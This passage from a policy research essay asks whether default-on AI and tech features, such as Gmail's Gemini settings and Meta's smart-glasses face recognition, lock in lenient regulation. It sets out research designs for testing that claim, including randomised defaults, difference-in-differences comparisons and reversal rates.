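Companies also choose when to launch. The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses* describes an internal memo, first reported by the New York Times, in which Meta planned to launch the feature while the groups likely to attack it were busy with other concerns. If light regulation followed such a launch, it might be because critics were distracted rather than because many people wore the glasses.

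A third factor may produce both fast adoption and lenient rules. A country that is proud of its technology industry might take up new products quickly and regulate them lightly. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) shows how much such national differences can matter. Uber usually started operating before it dealt with the law. American cities mostly changed their rules to accommodate it, while Germany enforced its existing rules so firmly that Uber all but shut down there. Sweden barred Uber's cheapest service but adapted its taxi rules so that another could continue.

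Thelen attributes these outcomes to the different conflicts Uber set off in each country. In American cities the argument was about consumer choice, and in Sweden it was about tax. In Germany the national taxi association quickly took the matter to courts and officials, where the argument was about obeying the law. The strictness of the earlier rules doesn't explain the outcomes, because Sweden had regulated taxis less than the United States had.

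This is good evidence that deployment alone doesn't determine the rule, but the German case is ambiguous. The taxi association acted before Uber had many loyal customers, so someone who believes in lock-in could say Germany kept its strict rules because it stopped the deployment in time.

Lobbying can also work without changing public opinion. Besides mobilising its users, as Uber did, a company can rely on lawyers, donations and arguments about competitiveness. Researchers could separate the effect of deployment from that of lobbying by comparing features that companies lobbied for before launch with features that already had millions of users. If companies win as often in both cases, deployment adds nothing to the lobbying.

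Finally, people forget products that never launched. In June 2026, Meta removed face recognition code from its smart glasses app a day after WIRED reported finding it, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The code had reached 50 million phones, but Meta had not launched the feature, so a study of launched features would miss it. Leaving out such cases makes default-on features look harder to stop than they are. Relying on news reports can create the opposite bias, because launches reversed within days get more coverage than defaults that nobody contests.

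### Randomising the default

The best way to test whether living with a feature changes what people accept is to switch it on for a randomly chosen group. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues did something close to this with search engines in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited 2,354 desktop computer users, installed software that recorded their searches, and published their analysis plan in advance.

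The researchers required one group to choose a default search engine, and only 1.2% of its Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing. They offered another group $10 to make Bing the default for two days and did not intervene after that. Among the 81% of Google users who accepted, Bing's share was still 46% two months later. Of the people who stayed with Bing, 38% said they did so because they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

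Google users whom the researchers paid to try Bing for two weeks also came to rate its quality 0.6 standard deviations higher. But people can like Bing and still object to Microsoft installing it without asking, so an AI version of the experiment would need to ask whether companies should be free to switch on AI features without permission, and whether the law should require opt-in. It should also ask about other companies' products, because the hypothesis is that one default changes what people accept elsewhere.

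The survey should also come long after the change, and a year's delay would be a sensible minimum. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. But they chose immediately afterwards, so the experience may have been fresh in their minds. The researchers then ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI (2026) to look for a lasting change. Even a month is short for this purpose, since the small shift in expectations after the Supreme Court's ruling on phone searches took up to a year to disappear.

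To measure a feature's effect, a study needs some participants who go without it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, people in every experimental group found the chatbot more competent and useful as the sessions went on. Because every group had a chatbot, comparing the groups can't measure the effect of having one.

Changes in attitudes can also be misread when a survey is narrow. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. By the end, they rated themselves as more dependent on AI, and their average score for negative attitudes to it had fallen from 3.45 to 3.17. Their score for positive attitudes had also fallen, from 3.84 to 3.65, which looks more like fading interest than growing approval. Without the positive scores, the results could be mistaken for evidence that use had worn down people's objections.

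Outsiders can run some of these experiments without a company's help. *An engine not a camera* (2024) used a browser extension that imitated changes to the way Google and Bing arrange their results. A similar extension could hide AI summaries from a random half of its users for a year. However, it would miss most of what people do on phones. It would also measure the effect of removing a familiar feature, and people who have got used to a feature may still tolerate it after it is gone.

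A randomised experiment could also underestimate lock-in, because people without the feature still hear about it from friends and see it in the news. If expectations spread through a whole society, they will shift in both groups, and the experiment will show no difference between them. Comparing countries avoids much of this problem but has other problems.

### Gmail's regional defaults

Gmail's default settings provide a nearly ready-made comparison between countries. Google says Gmail's smart features are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland or the UK. It tells workplace administrators that the features are on by default everywhere else. They include Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can summarise emails and write drafts. Researchers could ask people in both groups of countries what they think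 companies may switch on without asking.

However, Google relies on consent as its legal ground for using people's emails in this way in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, so the "off" countries are largely ones where privacy law was already strict. If surveys found Germans less tolerant of default-on AI than Americans, they might have been less tolerant all along. Researchers would need surveys from before the change as well as after it. For Gemini, the earlier surveys would have to predate 2025, when Google added it to these settings.

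Each setting also controls several features. One switch covers Gemini, personalised search and automatic calendar entries for flights, while another covers inbox tabs, suggested text and package tracking. An American who leaves the first switch on may want only the calendar entries. Researchers therefore could not attribute a difference between countries to Gemini alone.

A feature that is off by default doesn't always stay off until a user looks for it. On workplace accounts, administrators can set the default. If an administrator in Europe or Japan doesn't set one, users see a pop-up asking them to decide, according to Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*. Those users have to choose, as they do with Apple's tracking prompt, so comparing them with users who have the feature on by default isn't a comparison of on and off defaults.

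People's actual settings may differ from the stated default. In *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, the technology writer Martin Brinkmann (2025) found the features on in one account, although Google describes them as off by default in Europe. One account is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to check participants' settings. Europeans also encounter AI that is on by default in other products, including WhatsApp, so Gmail's default changes only a small part of their exposure.

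### A difference of seven points

Suppose researchers overcome these problems and survey two regions before a company launches an AI email assistant. In both, 40% of people say a company may switch on such a feature without asking. A year later, the figure is 52% in the region where the assistant is on by default and 45% in the region where it is off.

Acceptance rose by 12 points in the first region, but some of that would probably have happened anyway. The other region's 5-point rise is an estimate of how much. Subtracting one change from the other gives the effect of the default:

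(52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7 percentage points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The result also depends on who happened to answer the surveys. If each survey uses a new sample of *n* people, the variance of the estimate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four percentages, or about 0.977/*n*. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The effect must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, so a 7-point effect needs a standard error of 2.5 points. This requires 0.977/0.025², or about 1,600 people in each of the four samples.

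Even with those 6,400 interviews, the estimate would be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 12 points. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people. A randomised experiment would need far fewer people, with about 800 in each of two groups to detect a difference between 52% and 45% at the end of the year.

A larger survey can't solve the main problem, which is that other things happen in the two regions during the year. Imagine that acceptance in the "off" region would have risen to 50%, but a data leak at a local email company makes people there warier and holds it to 45%. If the true effect of the default is 2 points, the researchers would calculate 7, because their estimate would include the 5-point effect of the leak.

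Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, consider a comparison between one group that receives a treatment and one that doesn't. The comparison estimates the treatment's effect plus the effect of anything else that happened to the first group, minus the effect of anything else that happened to the second. Interviewing more people makes this combined estimate more precise but can't separate the treatment's effect from the rest. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) likewise explains that the effects of events that hit a whole region don't average out, however many of its residents take part.

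Adding more regions helps only if enough of them have the feature. Alvarez and colleagues simulated comparing one treated unit with 100 untreated ones when the treatment had no effect. A standard statistical test gave a false positive 84% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%. Other tests do better, but they rely on stronger assumptions, such as that unrelated events vary as much in the treated region as in the others.

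Researchers can estimate how much unrelated events matter by surveying both regions for several years before the launch. If the regions' yearly changes have never differed by more than 3 points, researchers can reasonably assume that unrelated events shifted the 7-point difference by at most 3 points in either direction. The default's effect would then be between 4 and 10 points, before allowing for sampling error. They could also ask about an AI practice that has the same default in both regions. If acceptance of that practice also rose 5 points more in the "on" region, the email assistant probably accounts for only 2 of the 7 points. Launching in many countries in a random order would be the best solution, but only the company can arrange that.

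### Following a rule through its drafts

A reliable estimate of 7 points would show that a default changed expectations, but not that anyone wrote a laxer rule because of that change. To show that, researchers have to read the documents: they could collect every draft of a rule, the consultation responses, the impact assessments and any later judgments, then mark each place where somebody gives existing practice as a reason.

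The most convincing evidence would be a strict draft that officials relaxed after learning how many people or businesses depended on the feature, along with an official explanation giving that dependence as the reason. The order of events can also rule out a cause. ChatGPT's release can't explain why the AI Act exempts existing systems, because that exemption was in the Commission's proposal before ChatGPT existed. Court judgments also need careful reading. The Cologne court discussed what Meta's users could expect, but it allowed training on older posts for which it had not established any such expectation.

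The reasons officials give are not always their real ones. A legislator may cite a product's popularity to defend a decision made for other reasons, or worry about angry users without writing it down. One check is to find a similar rule for a feature that nobody had launched. If officials were equally lenient there, existing use probably made little difference. The people who mark the documents should not know which features were already in use, or they might find what they expect.

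Researchers can also count outcomes in many places at once. Drapalova and Wegrich (2024), in *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe*, recorded how 99 European cities dealt with Uber and Airbnb, 198 cases in all. In 2019, cities had written new rules in 104 cases, enforced existing rules in 40 and banned the service in 11. In the rest, they had no rules for it. By 2022, cities were enforcing existing rules in 51% of cases, up from 20%.

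This counts against the idea that a company's early arrival settles the rules permanently. But Drapalova and Wegrich treated new rules as a sign that the company had disrupted the old ones, and didn't record whether each new rule was stricter or looser. Both companies also kept operating in most of the cities that enforced existing rules. Airbnb had listings in all 99 cities, so the study can't show how a city would have regulated short-term rentals if Airbnb had stayed away.

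Another approach is to compare similar features that companies launched before and after a rule. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems will produce many such pairs. The Act itself gives the older tools lighter duties, so that difference is not new evidence. Legislators' next steps will be more informative. They might end the exemption, or they might extend it to later tools because the older ones have caused no scandal. Researchers should also check whether launches cluster just before the deadline. If companies rush to release their riskiest tools before then, the older and newer tools will not be comparable.

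### Results for and against

Researchers should decide what would count as evidence before they see the results. Otherwise, they can make almost any outcome fit the claim that deployment fixed the rules. In Zuboff's cycle, for example, even a company's retreat counts as a stage of its advance.

| Test | Would support lock-in | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random default, survey a year later | People with the feature on are more willing to let companies switch on similar ones | No difference, or more support for opt-in rules among people with the feature |
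| Surveys in many countries over several years | Acceptance rises faster in most "on" countries than in "off" ones | The gap between them grows no faster than it did before the launch |
| Drafts and judgments | Officials relax a strict draft because people or firms already depend on the feature | Officials are equally lenient towards features nobody has launched |
| Similar features before and after a rule | Authorities keep favouring the older feature although it is equally risky | Authorities hold both to the same standard |
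| Reversal rate | Widely used features are reversed less often than equally risky ones with few users | Both are reversed about equally often |

The first two tests cover only lock-in through public opinion. The other three also cover the installed base.

The reversal rate is the share of default-on features that a company withdraws or makes opt-in, or that an authority restricts, within a set time. Researchers must fix that time in advance, because they could otherwise choose a short period to support the claim of lock-in or a long one to dispute it. Counting partial reversals, the rate for Facebook's four contested defaults is two out of four after two years, three after ten and four after 20.

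The reversal rate can fall even if features do not become harder to remove. Suppose companies launch 100 features, of which 20 are bad and 80 are harmless. Every year, half of the remaining bad ones and 2% of the remaining harmless ones are reversed. The overall rate falls from about 12% in the first year to 5% in the third because most of the bad ones are already gone, not because any feature has become harder to reverse. The test therefore has to compare features with similar risks.

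A workable study might list every AI feature that large companies switch on by default in 2027 and follow each one until the end of 2032. Researchers would rate each feature's risk at launch, before anyone knew whether it would be reversed. They could agree to count the result as support for lock-in only if widely used features were reversed at most half as often as equally risky features with few users. Distinguishing a 10% reversal rate from a 20% rate would take about 200 features in each group. That is a lot, but Beignon and colleagues collected 90 examples in four months without a systematic search.

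### What only companies know

Companies could measure how their defaults affect use more easily than anyone else, because they routinely test changes on random groups of users. They know how many people opened the settings page and left a feature on, how many turned it off and how many started it by accident. They also know which features they tested and abandoned, and why they launched the others where and when they did. Without the companies' records, outsiders can't tell how often companies avoided launching in a country because they expected a strict regulator.

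Some companies share data with researchers. Microsoft gave Allcott and colleagues internal search logs from Bing, and OpenAI worked on the month-long chatbot study. But a company can decline to help with a study that might embarrass it. The EU's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to demand data from the largest platforms and search engines, though only to study systemic risks in the EU and measures against them. Such data is unlikely to include internal discussions about when critics will be too busy to object. Outsiders know of Meta's plan only because the New York Times saw the memo.
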